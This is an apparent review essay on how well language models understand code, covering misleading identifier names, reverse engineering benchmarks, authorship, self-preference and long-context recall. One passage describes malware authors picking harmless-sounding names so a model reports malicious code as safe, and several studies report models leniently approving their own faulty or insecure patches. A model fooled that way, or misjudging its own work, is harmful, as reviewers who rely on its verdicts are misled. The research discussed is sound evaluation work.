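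Two more tasks were searching for the function that matches a description and summarising a function in one sentence. The search score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right function, so it is 1 if that function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3, a model made for search, fell from 0.91 with the original names to 0.47 with misleading ones. The summaries got worse too, but their score, which counts words shared with a reference summary, can't show much about comprehension. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.0 on intact code with placeholder names, and also 15.0 when the researchers shuffled every word and symbol of the original code at random.

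Names mattered less when nearby code made the answer clear. In a separate control, researchers asked three models to state the type (such as whole number, text or list) of 317 variables, chosen because the surrounding lines made their types clear. GPT-4o-mini was right for 82.6% with the original name, 79.5% with a placeholder and 84.9% with a misleading name. Accuracy for GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 70B changed by at most about three points, and no renaming changed accuracy significantly.

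Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less influence when the answer doesn't depend on them, which limits their main finding. But they renamed only one variable in this control, so the comparison is not quite even. When they changed single names in the summary task, function names had the largest effect and local variables the smallest, so part of the difference may come from the milder edit.

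The researchers tried telling the models that names might be wrong, showing them examples, and having them replace the names with placeholders before answering. Each method narrowed the performance gap between code with original names and code with misleading ones, but none eliminated it.

### Other edits, and newer models

Models did much worse in an earlier study. In *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, Haroon, Gill and colleagues (2025) planted one-line faults in 1,307 Java and Python programs averaging about 250 lines. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which line was wrong. Whenever a model found the fault, the researchers edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked again. The models then missed 81% of the faults they had found before.

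In one example, a program places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, but a bug stops a loop one row early. GPT-4o found the bug. The researchers then renamed the main function and the board variable, and added a comment saying that the code counts queens. After these changes, GPT-4o identified a different line as the bug.

Misleading comments and dead code, which never runs, distracted models more than misleading names did. Models still found 28.7% of the faults after the researchers gave variables misleading names, 24.6% after they added misleading comments, and 18.5% after they inserted dead code. Position also mattered. Of the faults that models located, 60% were in the first quarter of a program and only 13% were in the last.

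The 81% probably overstates the effect of the edits. An answer counted only if it gave the exact line number, so a model that found the fault but miscounted the lines failed. Reordering the functions, which only moves lines around, cut success by 83%. The researchers also retested only the successes, some of which must have been lucky guesses that often wouldn't recur even on an unchanged program. The models are old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

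Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer models on CRUXEval, the set of short output-prediction problems. They replaced the names with common but irrelevant ones from popular Python projects. In separate tests they restructured the code, for example by rewriting one kind of loop as another, or kept the code and changed the inputs:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured | New inputs |
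|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro hardly needed the names. For 97% of the programs, it also predicted the correct output for all ten new inputs, which is hard to do without following the code.

Another of the study's results counts against the apparent conclusion that wrong names confuse GPT-5.2. When the researchers reworded the question to ask for attention to types and possible errors, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original programs with their original inputs. The names were unchanged, so they can't explain the drop. More likely, GPT-5.2 had seen the published questions and answers in training and was recognising the test. About 76% is probably what it could work out at its default settings, perhaps without written reasoning.

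### Whether models struggle where people do

If a model follows code, we would expect it to struggle with the same programs as people who follow code, because both must track the same steps. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, looked for such a match using obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read without changing what it does. In an earlier experiment, 50 computer science students had predicted the outputs of 20 short functions. Each function came in five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with its steps scattered among artificial branches, and one with both meaningless names and scattered steps.

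The researchers gave the same tasks to seven small models of up to 8 billion parameters. For the four reasoning models, success on a task correlated modestly with the students' success, at 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three (two specialised in code and one tuned to follow instructions), the correlation was 0.02 to 0.10, which is no detectable relation. A higher correlation doesn't mean that a model reads code well, since Phi-4 Mini had the highest and got only about 4% of the answers right.

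The best of the seven, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, repeated the pattern in Face/Off. It scored 63.8% on the original code, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. Misleading names therefore lowered its score even though it wrote out its reasoning.

The students' overall score fell slightly, from 40.5% on the original code to 38.0% with misleading names. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, scoring 55.6% compared with 40.5% on the original code, and no model showed a comparable gain. Le and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers rely more on structure than on names. The evidence is thin, since 55.6% is consistent with 15 right answers out of 27.

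### Code without helpful names

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor. The compiled program can run without the names the programmer chose, and companies often remove them before release. Understanding such a program, called reverse engineering, is a good test of whether models can make sense of code without names.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small compiled programs that human analysts had studied before. The models could use a professional analysis tool but could not run the programs. The researchers scored the models' reports out of seven for understanding. For GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, a statistical test ruled out scores more than one point below those of the best human analysts. Richer versions of the code, including the original source, helped the weaker open models but made no significant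 difference to the leading proprietary ones. Each condition had only five runs, so the study could have missed a small effect.

SRE-Bench is a much larger test of the same skill. According to *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs, which average about 17,000 lines. They have kept the programs private so that models can't have seen them in training, and compiled them in different ways into 262 versions, each with six tasks. For example, a model may get a program that compresses files into an unknown format and have to write another that restores the files exactly. Given a game, it has to find hidden events that never occur in normal play.

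OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. These runs had no spending limit and no safeguards against misuse. Spence and colleagues found that, with both in place, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the versions that produced a gradable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 82.3%, but it refused so many tasks that only 181 of the 262 versions were gradable.

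The specialists compiled the same whole programs with and without names, which changes the text a model reads but not what the programs do. Without names, the four weakest models lost between 50% and 71% of their score, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra scored about 5.4 out of 6 either way. So language models do not inherently depend on names, and the strongest ones mostly no longer do.

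The benchmark's designers tried to make familiar patterns useless or misleading. In the firmware (software built into a device), they included encryption that resembles a well-known method but works differently. GPT-5.6 Sol still got full marks on the firmware that produced a gradable result, though there were only six versions.

The researchers also tried to measure how much recognition helps. They changed about 200 lines of a published compression program, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 solved all eight compiled versions for two or three dollars each. On the benchmark's own compression program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, for $24 to $31 each. They attribute the difference to the public code in the first program. Some of the difference may be due to the second program's greater complexity, since both models also solved every version of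 a small, 1,100-line private program.

These results weaken the suspicion that leading models can only recognise familiar code. However, SRE-Bench lets models run the programs and inspect them as they run, so its scores don't measure reading alone. The models in Face/Off and the obfuscation study coped well with missing names but badly with wrong ones, so GPT-6 Astra's steady performance without names doesn't show that it would cope with misleading ones.

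### Whether relying on names is a fault

Human readers rely on names too, and in most code names are good evidence of what the code does. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster, and misleading landmarks in the code gave them wrong first impressions.

A reader predicting a function's output should ignore the names in it, because the computer would return the same result whatever they were. But names are hard to do without when working out what the function is for. If we renamed everything in `late_fee`, nothing in its ten lines would show that the numbers are money or that anyone has paid late.

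Finding faults requires both the names and the code. `sort_scores` is faulty only because its name implies that it sorts. The same code would be correct if the function were called `keep_rising_scores`. The reader has to treat the name as a claim and check it against the code. A reader who assumes the name is accurate misses the functions whose code doesn't match their names.

Relying on names is most dangerous when someone chooses them to deceive. Le and colleagues warn that malware writers could pick harmless-sounding names so that a model reports the code as safe. An attacker with access to the same model could keep trying names until one worked. The model's confidence might not reveal the deception, because in Le and colleagues' experiments misleading names made the model more confident in its wrong answers on about half of the tasks and less confident on the rest. Honest programmers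 can create the same problem by changing what a function does without renaming it.

Hiding all names from the model would prevent them from misleading it, but would also remove the claims that a reviewer needs to check. When Shen and colleagues trained three small models on anonymised code, the models coped better with misleading names but did worse on ordinary code. A reviewer could instead have the model describe each function twice, once with its names and once with placeholders, and look closely wherever the descriptions differ. For `sort_scores`, the description without names should mention that the function drops items. This roughly doubles the amount of reading, and it works only if the model can follow the code without names.

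## Whether it matters who wrote the code

The sceptic's second premise was that the author knows things the code does not contain, which puts every other reader at a disadvantage, even one who checks every name against the code. This premise is harder to apply to a model than to a person. People often ask a model to read code that the same model wrote last week, and it isn't obvious that the model still counts as the author in any useful sense.

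### What only the author knows

If `late_fee` exempts small balances because of a regulation, but nothing in the code records this, a programmer who deletes the exemption to simplify the function puts the company in breach of the law. The code also doesn't show which alternatives its author rejected. A colleague might simplify the loop to a single multiplication without knowing that the author kept the loop because the company planned to stop charging for public holidays.

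*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi et al., 2026) starts from an earlier study of 900 review discussions, which found seven kinds of information that reviewers look for, including the reason for a change, whether it is necessary, and whether another solution would be better. When the author is a person, reviewers often find out by asking.

Anyone can look up some of what a pull request leaves out, though not reasons that nobody wrote down. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known faults and found that catching many of the ones they missed required knowledge of other parts of the codebase, or of how a software library or communication protocol behaves.

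### Naur's argument

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic case for the premise in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in Ryle's sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

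Naur's evidence was two cases from industry. In one, a team that had written a compiler gave a second team the annotated program and extensive design notes so that the second team could extend the compiler to a slightly larger programming language. The second team was capable and motivated, but in several major instances it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and would have ruined its simple structure. The original team spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

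The other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage, and they needed only the annotated code and what they already knew. Programmers at the sites that used the system had full documentation and guidance, yet they regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could clear up easily.

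Naur concluded that someone who has the theory of a program knows more than the documents record in three ways:

- They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and why the program ignores everything else.
- They can say why each part is the way it is.
- They can see how best to fit in a new demand, because they notice which existing part of the program it resembles.

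The last of these is the basis for Naur's strongest claim. Naur argued that people recognise a new demand's resemblance to an old one as they recognise a face or a tune, by criteria nobody can write down. The theory therefore can't be put fully into words, and a newcomer has to acquire it by working with people who have it. Naur considered a program dead once the last of them leaves, even if it still runs, and called rebuilding its theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible".

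Naur's evidence doesn't show that a program's design can't be written down. In the compiler case, he says the documentation discussed at length the facilities that the second team overlooked. The team had the knowledge on paper and failed to apply it, which shows that learning a design by reading is hard. In the monitoring case, the experts had spent years with the system, and Naur doesn't compare them with outsiders who had studied it for as long.

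The argument from resemblance also has a gap. People can learn to recognise a face from examples without being able to state the criteria, and so can software. A model might therefore learn from examples to recognise which changes suit a program, even though nobody has written the rules.

Naur also makes a weaker claim, that a revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with parts of the program. This claim is more plausible, and it is enough for the sceptic's argument. A reader of `late_fee` can explain all ten lines consistently and still be wrong about why small balances are exempt.

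### Replies to Naur

Donald Knuth, another computer scientist, held the opposite view. He assumed that good prose can convey a program's theory, so in his literate programming the author writes the program and an essay explaining it as a single document. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) compares the two views and applies them to models. A model's parameters don't change while it works with a programmer, so on Naur's view the model cannot learn the theory, and the programmer has to hold all of it. Burke has designed a language that keeps explanation, code and tests in one file, but hasn't yet tested whether models work better with it.

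Barn and Clark argue that a program may have several theories rather than one, and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. Otherwise people could test a theory only by building the program, which would be too late.

Monperrus (2026) argues in *Knowledge as Code* that code stores knowledge outside any one person's mind and, unlike prose, lets a machine check it. That suggests another reply to Naur, since programmers could put some of what they know into the code. One of Monperrus's examples is a simplified program for radiotherapy. It contains the measured output of a particular machine and a comment giving the date of the measurement. It also includes a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more, so anyone who runs the test will find out if the machine has drifted.

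A test could settle one of the doubts about `late_fee` in the same way. If a test specified that a customer who is five days late paying 2,000 cents owes a 50-cent fee, a reader would know that the fifth line is a mistake. But no test would explain why small balances are exempt or why the author kept the loop. Those reasons would need a comment, which the author might not have written if they seemed obvious.

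In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) studied how much a language model can recover of a project's design when the author is gone. Models wrote design documents for existing projects without seeing the source code, using a map of how each project's parts depended on one another and files such as the project's introduction for users. A coding agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries, sometimes from a recovered statement of purpose alone and sometimes with recovered requirements and architecture as well.

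The extra documents made no significant difference to how many hidden tests the rebuilt libraries passed (33.7% against 35.8%). But they brought the libraries' division into modules closer to the original, raising a similarity score from 0.54 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. So a model can recover something of how the original programmers organised their work. The experiment shows much less about their reasons. Sas and colleagues note that code does not determine a unique intent, and some of the intent the models recovered may have come from the introductions, which the projects' developers supplied.

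### What counts as a model's own code

"Code it did not write" can mean several things for a model, depending on where the code came from and what else is in the context window:

| Who wrote the code | What the model may have besides the code |
|---|---|
| The same model, in this session | The request, the files it opened, its failed attempts and its test results |
| The same model, in an earlier session | Any notes or history that someone saved |
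| Another model | Any notes or history that someone saved |
| A person | Comments, notes and history, and perhaps the chance to ask |

A model in a new session is in nearly the same position with its own earlier code as with another model's. Writing the code didn't change its parameters, so whatever it worked out about the code is lost unless somebody puts it back into the context as text. Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context Review* that this is true whether the earlier session ended a second ago or a year ago. A programmer who returns to old code usually remembers something about it, but the model keeps only its habits, which may make the code's style familiar and would probably lead it to write something similar again. From those habits alone, it can't know that it tried a flat fee last time and dropped it because a test failed.

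Even within one session, the model may lose some of what it knew when it wrote the code. Compaction can remove the record of failed attempts, and some systems discard a model's written reasoning after each answer.

A model can also be familiar with code from its training, which may have included a stranger's code but not anything the model has written since. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of a sample of changes from public projects almost word for word. None completed measurably more work on the projects it had memorised, although the study could have missed a moderate effect.

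If an agent's full record survives, it can replace some of the author's knowledge. Estes and colleagues compared what reviewers want to know with what such records contain. Edits that the agent made and then undid suggest alternatives it rejected, and a test that failed before the first edit suggests that the change was needed. In their assessment, the record contains a direct answer to only one question, where the code came from (the model and its instructions). It contains partial answers to most of the others, and no information about which colleague has the right expertise. They would label the agent's stated reasons as its own explanation, separate from what the commands and test results show. They have not yet tested whether reviewers who see this evidence make better decisions.

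### Whether a model works better with its own code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether models find their own earlier code easier to build on than other people's. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by earlier ones. The model handled each request in a new session. In one comparison, it received either the developers' code or its own earlier code, both of which had passed all the hidden tests.

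Models did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code. Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request averaged 1 percentage point lower on the model's own code, with differences ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time on its own code and 96.5% on the developers', while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.0% of the time on its own code and 93.2% on the developers'. Mistakes in the code mattered far more. When the previous request had left an undetected fault, models failed the next one 9 to 19 points more often than they failed the same request on the developers' code.

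A model therefore seems to get no practical benefit from having written the code in an earlier session. The result doesn't show that an author's private knowledge is useless, because every request came with a detailed specification and the models rarely had to guess what the code was for.

Song's experiment tested whether a reviewer does better when it knows the original request. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct:

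| What the reviewer had | F1, all work | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|
| New session, the work alone | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| New session, the work and the original request | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% | 31.9% |

Knowing the request didn't help. The reviewer with the request scored lower overall than the one without it, although the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). It also found fewer of the errors about whether the work would suit its intended setting (9% versus 13%), where background should matter most.

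This is weak evidence. The study is small, and Song excluded one of three runs of the first review in the original session because its records could not be verified. Song also planted the errors, so they weren't mistakes the model made by misunderstanding the request.

### Whether models recognise and favour their own code

A reader who knows who wrote the code may also be biased. Researchers distinguish between a model recognising its own code (self-recognition) and preferring it in a comparison (self-preference).

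Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found that models could barely recognize their own code. They showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written the solution. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other models' code, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 attempts.

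When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, they relied mostly on length and documentation. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked correctly in 83.9% of its pairs with DeepSeek-V3 and 31.5% of its pairs with GPT-5. Its own solution was the longer one in 89% of the DeepSeek pairs and 33% of the GPT-5 pairs.

Barkhordar and Thapa tested for self-preference by showing a model two solutions, one of them its own, and asking which was better without saying who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Its solutions may have been better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose them only 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek chose them 64.2% of the time. Claude Haiku favoured its own code by about 11 or 12 percentage points more than the other judges did. The gap was just as large when both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so correctness doesn't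 explain it.

Style seems to explain Claude Haiku's preference for its own code. The researchers removed comments and other documentation and replaced local names with generic ones, which left the programs' behaviour unchanged. Claude Haiku then chose its own solution 47.8% of the time, and Gemini chose Claude Haiku's solution 48.9% of the time. Claude Haiku had apparently been favouring well-documented code, which it usually writes. It also favoured documented solutions when judging code from two other models. The researchers found no clear self-preference in the other pairings they tested.

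These solutions were only 7 to 20 lines long on average, and most of the judges were small or older models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also found that self-preference is easy to overstate. Earlier studies had counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge often chose that as well. The judge had failed to solve the problem itself, so it was probably unsure which answer was right. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured. On coding problems, the remaining preference ranged from zero to about 10 percentage points across eleven models from 2024, and was statistically significant for seven.

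### Judging a patch in the session that produced it

Models are more biased when they judge code in the conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for real software projects and then rated them. In some trials, the model rated its patch in the same answer or in reply to a follow-up question. In others, the researchers put the same patch into a new conversation as the user's submission. The ten models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

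When the models judged their patches in the original conversation, they rated them as more correct and less risky than in a new one, and were more likely to approve insecure patches. In the correctness test, ratings from a new conversation separated patches that passed the projects' tests from those that failed with an AUROC of 0.99 (1 is perfect). AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in reply to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same answer. Ratings rose most for the faulty patches.

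Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. In a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias was also much weaker when researchers placed another model's patch in the conversation as though the judge had written it. So the model must be responding to something about work it has just produced, rather than to the author's name or the layout of the conversation alone. Giving one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

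Song's results partly agree. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, against 28.6% for a review in a new session, a statistically significant difference. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to 28.6% to show that a new session helps. Khullar and colleagues' result is better evidence of leniency because they compared ratings of the same patches and tested more models. However, they studied only short exchanges, so the size of the bias in a session of several hundred steps is unknown.

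### Knowledge against leniency

How much a model knows about code it wrote, and how leniently it judges that code, depend mainly on whether it is still in the session where it wrote it. In that session, the model may still have the request and its failed attempts in context, but it tends to rate its patch too highly. In a new session, it no longer has that knowledge, but it also loses most of the bias.

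The evidence for leniency is stronger than the evidence that a model benefits from being the author. This is partly because researchers usually supply a full specification and score the answers by running code, so their tests seldom depend on a reason that only the author knew. The sceptic's second premise therefore holds for knowledge that nobody recorded. It applies as much to a person who has just joined the project as to a model, and a model that wrote the code in an earlier session has no advantage over either.

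A company can avoid most of the leniency by having the model review its work in a new session, and can supply the missing knowledge as text, but that text may mislead the model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that every model approved a faulty condition in a task from Selenium, a project for automating web browsers. A comment and the pull request's description both gave the code's intended behavior, and the models treated it as the actual behavior.

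An author's note is most useful when it records something that the code can't show. For `late_fee`, a comment saying that the law exempts balances under 500 cents would stop a colleague from removing the exemption. But if the comment said that the function charges 25 cents for each day after the third, a reviewer who trusted it could miss the mistake in the fifth line.

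## How well models use the code that fits in the window

The sceptic's third premise was that models use long inputs unevenly, so the code for the small-balance exemption, or the comment explaining it, can be in the context window and still not affect the answer as it should. The model may fail to find the relevant line, or find it and fail to work out what it does. On standard tests, the leading models now almost always find what they need. It is harder to test whether they can also reason well about it in a long input, and there is less evidence that they can.

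### How attention draws on earlier text

Before a model produces a token, it combines information from the tokens already in its window. It does this through a mechanism called attention, which has four steps:

1. For the token it is processing, the model computes a list of numbers called a query.
2. For that token and every earlier one, it computes two more lists, a key for matching and a value that carries information.
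3. It compares the query with each key to get a score, which is high when the two match well.
4. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take an average of the values.

If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, token i gets the weight e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)), so a slightly higher score brings a much larger weight. A model runs many of these calculations in parallel and repeats them over dozens of layers, each using the previous layer's results. When the model reaches the last line of `late_fee`, for example, one calculation might give most of the weight to the earlier lines that change `fee`.

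Length can weaken this process because every token gets some of the weight. Suppose the target token scores 8 and all the others score 0. Since e^8 is about 2,981 and e^0 is 1, the target gets 2,981/3,981 of the weight, or 75%, among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only 3% among 100,000. Text that resembles the target takes far more weight per token. Eight near-matches with a score of 7 would cut the target's weight to 25%. But dilution isn't inevitable. If the model had learned to give the target a score of 20, the target would keep 99.8% of the weight among a million irrelevant tokens.

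The distance between tokens matters because a model must represent their order. Many models do this by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. A model that rarely had to connect distant tokens during training may score such pairs poorly.

SitePoint warned that models can neglect the middle of an input, which researchers call the "lost in the middle" effect. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites work that links such effects to how models encode position, the error measure that training reduces, and the makeup of the training data.

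### Finding a passage

Retrieval means finding a passage in the input and reproducing it. A common test is OpenAI's version of MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes giving the model a long conversation in which a user has asked for poems, essays and other pieces on various topics, then asking it to reproduce the piece that answered one particular request. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Searching for "tapir" isn't enough, because nothing in the second poem marks it as the second. The 8-needle version has eight similar pieces to tell apart.

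Scores on this version rose quickly during 2026:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a March comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 led with 76% at one million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. OpenAI published the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Muse Spark figures come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. It lists the same GPT-5.6 Sol scores as OpenAI, so the two companies probably ran the same version of the test.

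*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) uses MRCR as one of five tasks for comparing models, and notes that recent models still had room to improve on many of them. A year later, models have little room to improve on MRCR below half a million tokens. Context windows are growing too. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, 2026) describes a model with a window of four million tokens, or about 400,000 lines of code. At that length, the model scores 92.6% on RULER, a set of tests that includes retrieval, tracing links between facts and combining facts from different places.

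A model can retrieve almost perfectly from a million tokens and still do badly on many questions about code. Between versions 1.2 and 1.3 of Muse Spark, the score on the longest MRCR inputs rose by 42.6 points, while the score on SWE Atlas, a set of questions about codebases, rose by 13.2 points, from 46.2 to 59.4. The two scales aren't comparable, and a model can fail a question about a codebase for reasons unrelated to length.

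### Copying a function and knowing what it does

Štorek and colleagues used the same code to test lexical recall, which is reproducing code from the context word for word, and semantic recall, which is using the code according to what it does when run.

Researchers placed one short Python function among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated ones, at each of 11 evenly spaced positions, in inputs of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. To test lexical recall, they put a random six-digit key at the start of every line and asked the model for the function between two given keys. To test semantic recall, they asked what the function returns for a given input, using the 800 functions from CRUXEval. The main results cover GPT-4.1 and five open models: DeepSeek Coder V2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, Codestral 22B and Gemma 3 27B.

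The researchers also wanted functions that no model could answer by recognising something familiar, so they generated 800 of their own and called the task SemTrace. Here is one, with its variables renamed:

```python
def f(n):
    out = [0, 0, 0, 0]
    out[0] = n - 43
    out[2] = n - 65
    out[1] = n + 88
    out[3] = n - 74
    return out
```

Suppose the input is 81. The first assignment puts 81 − 43 = 38 at position 0, which is the front of the list because Python counts from 0. The second puts 81 − 65 = 16 at position 2, the third puts 81 + 88 = 169 at position 1, and the last puts 81 − 74 = 7 at position 3. The function therefore returns [38, 169, 16, 7]. Someone who listed the results in the order of the lines would get [38, 16, 169, 7].

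The sums are easy, but the numbers are random, from −100 to 99, so a model that hasn't used a line has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing its result, and about a 1 in 1.6 billion chance of guessing all four.

The models could copy a function with over 95% accuracy wherever it appeared in the input, but how accurately they predicted its output depended heavily on its position. The median drop from each model's best position was 2.39% for copying (lexical recall), 53.36% for predicting outputs on CRUXEval and 92.73% for SemTrace. On CRUXEval, accuracy was usually lowest when the function was 60% to 80% of the way through the input.

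These drops are relative, so they look larger than they would in percentage points. On the longest inputs, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B lost 91.38% of its best SemTrace score, or 53 percentage points, so its accuracy must have fallen from about 58% to about 5%. It had scored 85% on the function alone. Codestral and Gemma fell to zero, but their drops mean less because they had scored only 23% and 12% on the function alone.

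The pattern was similar in two other programming languages. Across four models, the median drop was 80.39% on a JavaScript version of SemTrace and 76.12% on a PHP version, although several models scored close to zero there wherever the function was placed.

### The line-removal test

Štorek and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell less on CRUXEval than on SemTrace because models can often answer CRUXEval questions without using all the code. To test this, they deleted lines from the CRUXEval functions in every possible combination, which gave 71,994 incomplete functions. They counted an answer as correct if it was correct for the complete function.

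Let R(C) be a model's accuracy on a complete function C, and R(C′) its accuracy on a version with lines missing. The researchers define the sensitivity of the task as the average, over all the incomplete versions, of

(R(C) − R(C′)) / (R(C) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on the complete function and 60%, 40% and 20% of the time on three incomplete versions. It has lost 25%, 50% and 75% of its accuracy, so the sensitivity is 0.5. A value near 1 means that the model needs nearly every line, and a value near 0 means that it can answer without most of them.

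For comparison, the researchers ran the incomplete functions in Python. Deleting a single line cut the share of correct results by 76 percentage points, and almost none were correct when more than 20% of the lines were missing. The models lost much less accuracy. With half the lines missing, they lost an average of 59.74% of their accuracy at predicting outputs and 44.15% at predicting inputs.

Some of this difference comes from sensible guessing. If we delete `fee = 0` from `late_fee`, Python stops with an error at `fee += 25`. A programmer would assume the fee starts at zero and still answer 25 for the customer who is five days late with 2,000 cents. A model that does the same has read the remaining lines well. But guesses like this probably can't explain how models kept two-fifths of their accuracy with half of each function missing. So Štorek and colleagues reasonably conclude that CRUXEval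 understates the effect of position, though whether Python can run the code is too strict a test of whether a reader can understand it.

### Objections to the SemTrace result

GPT-4.1 scored almost perfectly on SemTrace wherever the function appeared in the input. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorised two-digit arithmetic, so they tested it with longer numbers. Position still made no difference with three digits. With four digits, accuracy dropped by up to 31 percentage points in the middle of the input, and with six digits by up to 43% of its best score.

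The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4.1's semantic recall is as fragile as that of the other models. But even if GPT-4.1 had memorized the answer to 81 − 43, it still had to use the code to take the 43 from the right line and put the result in the right place. Another explanation seems at least as likely. A model may be able to do only a limited amount of work in one step, and a long input and difficult sums may together exceed that limit. The position of the code would then matter only for tasks that are already near the limit.

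The two recall tests also give the model different clues. The lexical test provides a unique key to search for, while the semantic test provides only a line such as `assert f(81) == ??`, so the model has to find the function called `f`. Some wrong answers on the semantic test may therefore come from failing to find the function, even though the same models copy it perfectly when given the keys.

Other details suggest that the models often did find the function. They frequently got some numbers in the list right and others wrong. Gemma and Llama models sometimes gave an unfinished calculation such as "81-43" instead of the result, more often when the function was near the middle. The researchers counted these as correct, so the answers didn't contribute to the drop, but they show models retrieving a line without carrying out its operation.

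Much of this may not apply to current models. The longest inputs were about 16,000 tokens, or 1.6% of a one-million-token window, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. More importantly, the prompt ended partway through the answer, so the model had to give the whole list immediately, without reasoning in writing first. Written reasoning roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the output-prediction test of October 2026, even though no unrelated code surrounded the programs. A reasoning model can copy the SemTrace function into its working, so that the code is nearby, and then do one sum at a time. The 92.73% figure is therefore not a reliable predictor of how such a model would perform.

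### Whether length does harm by itself

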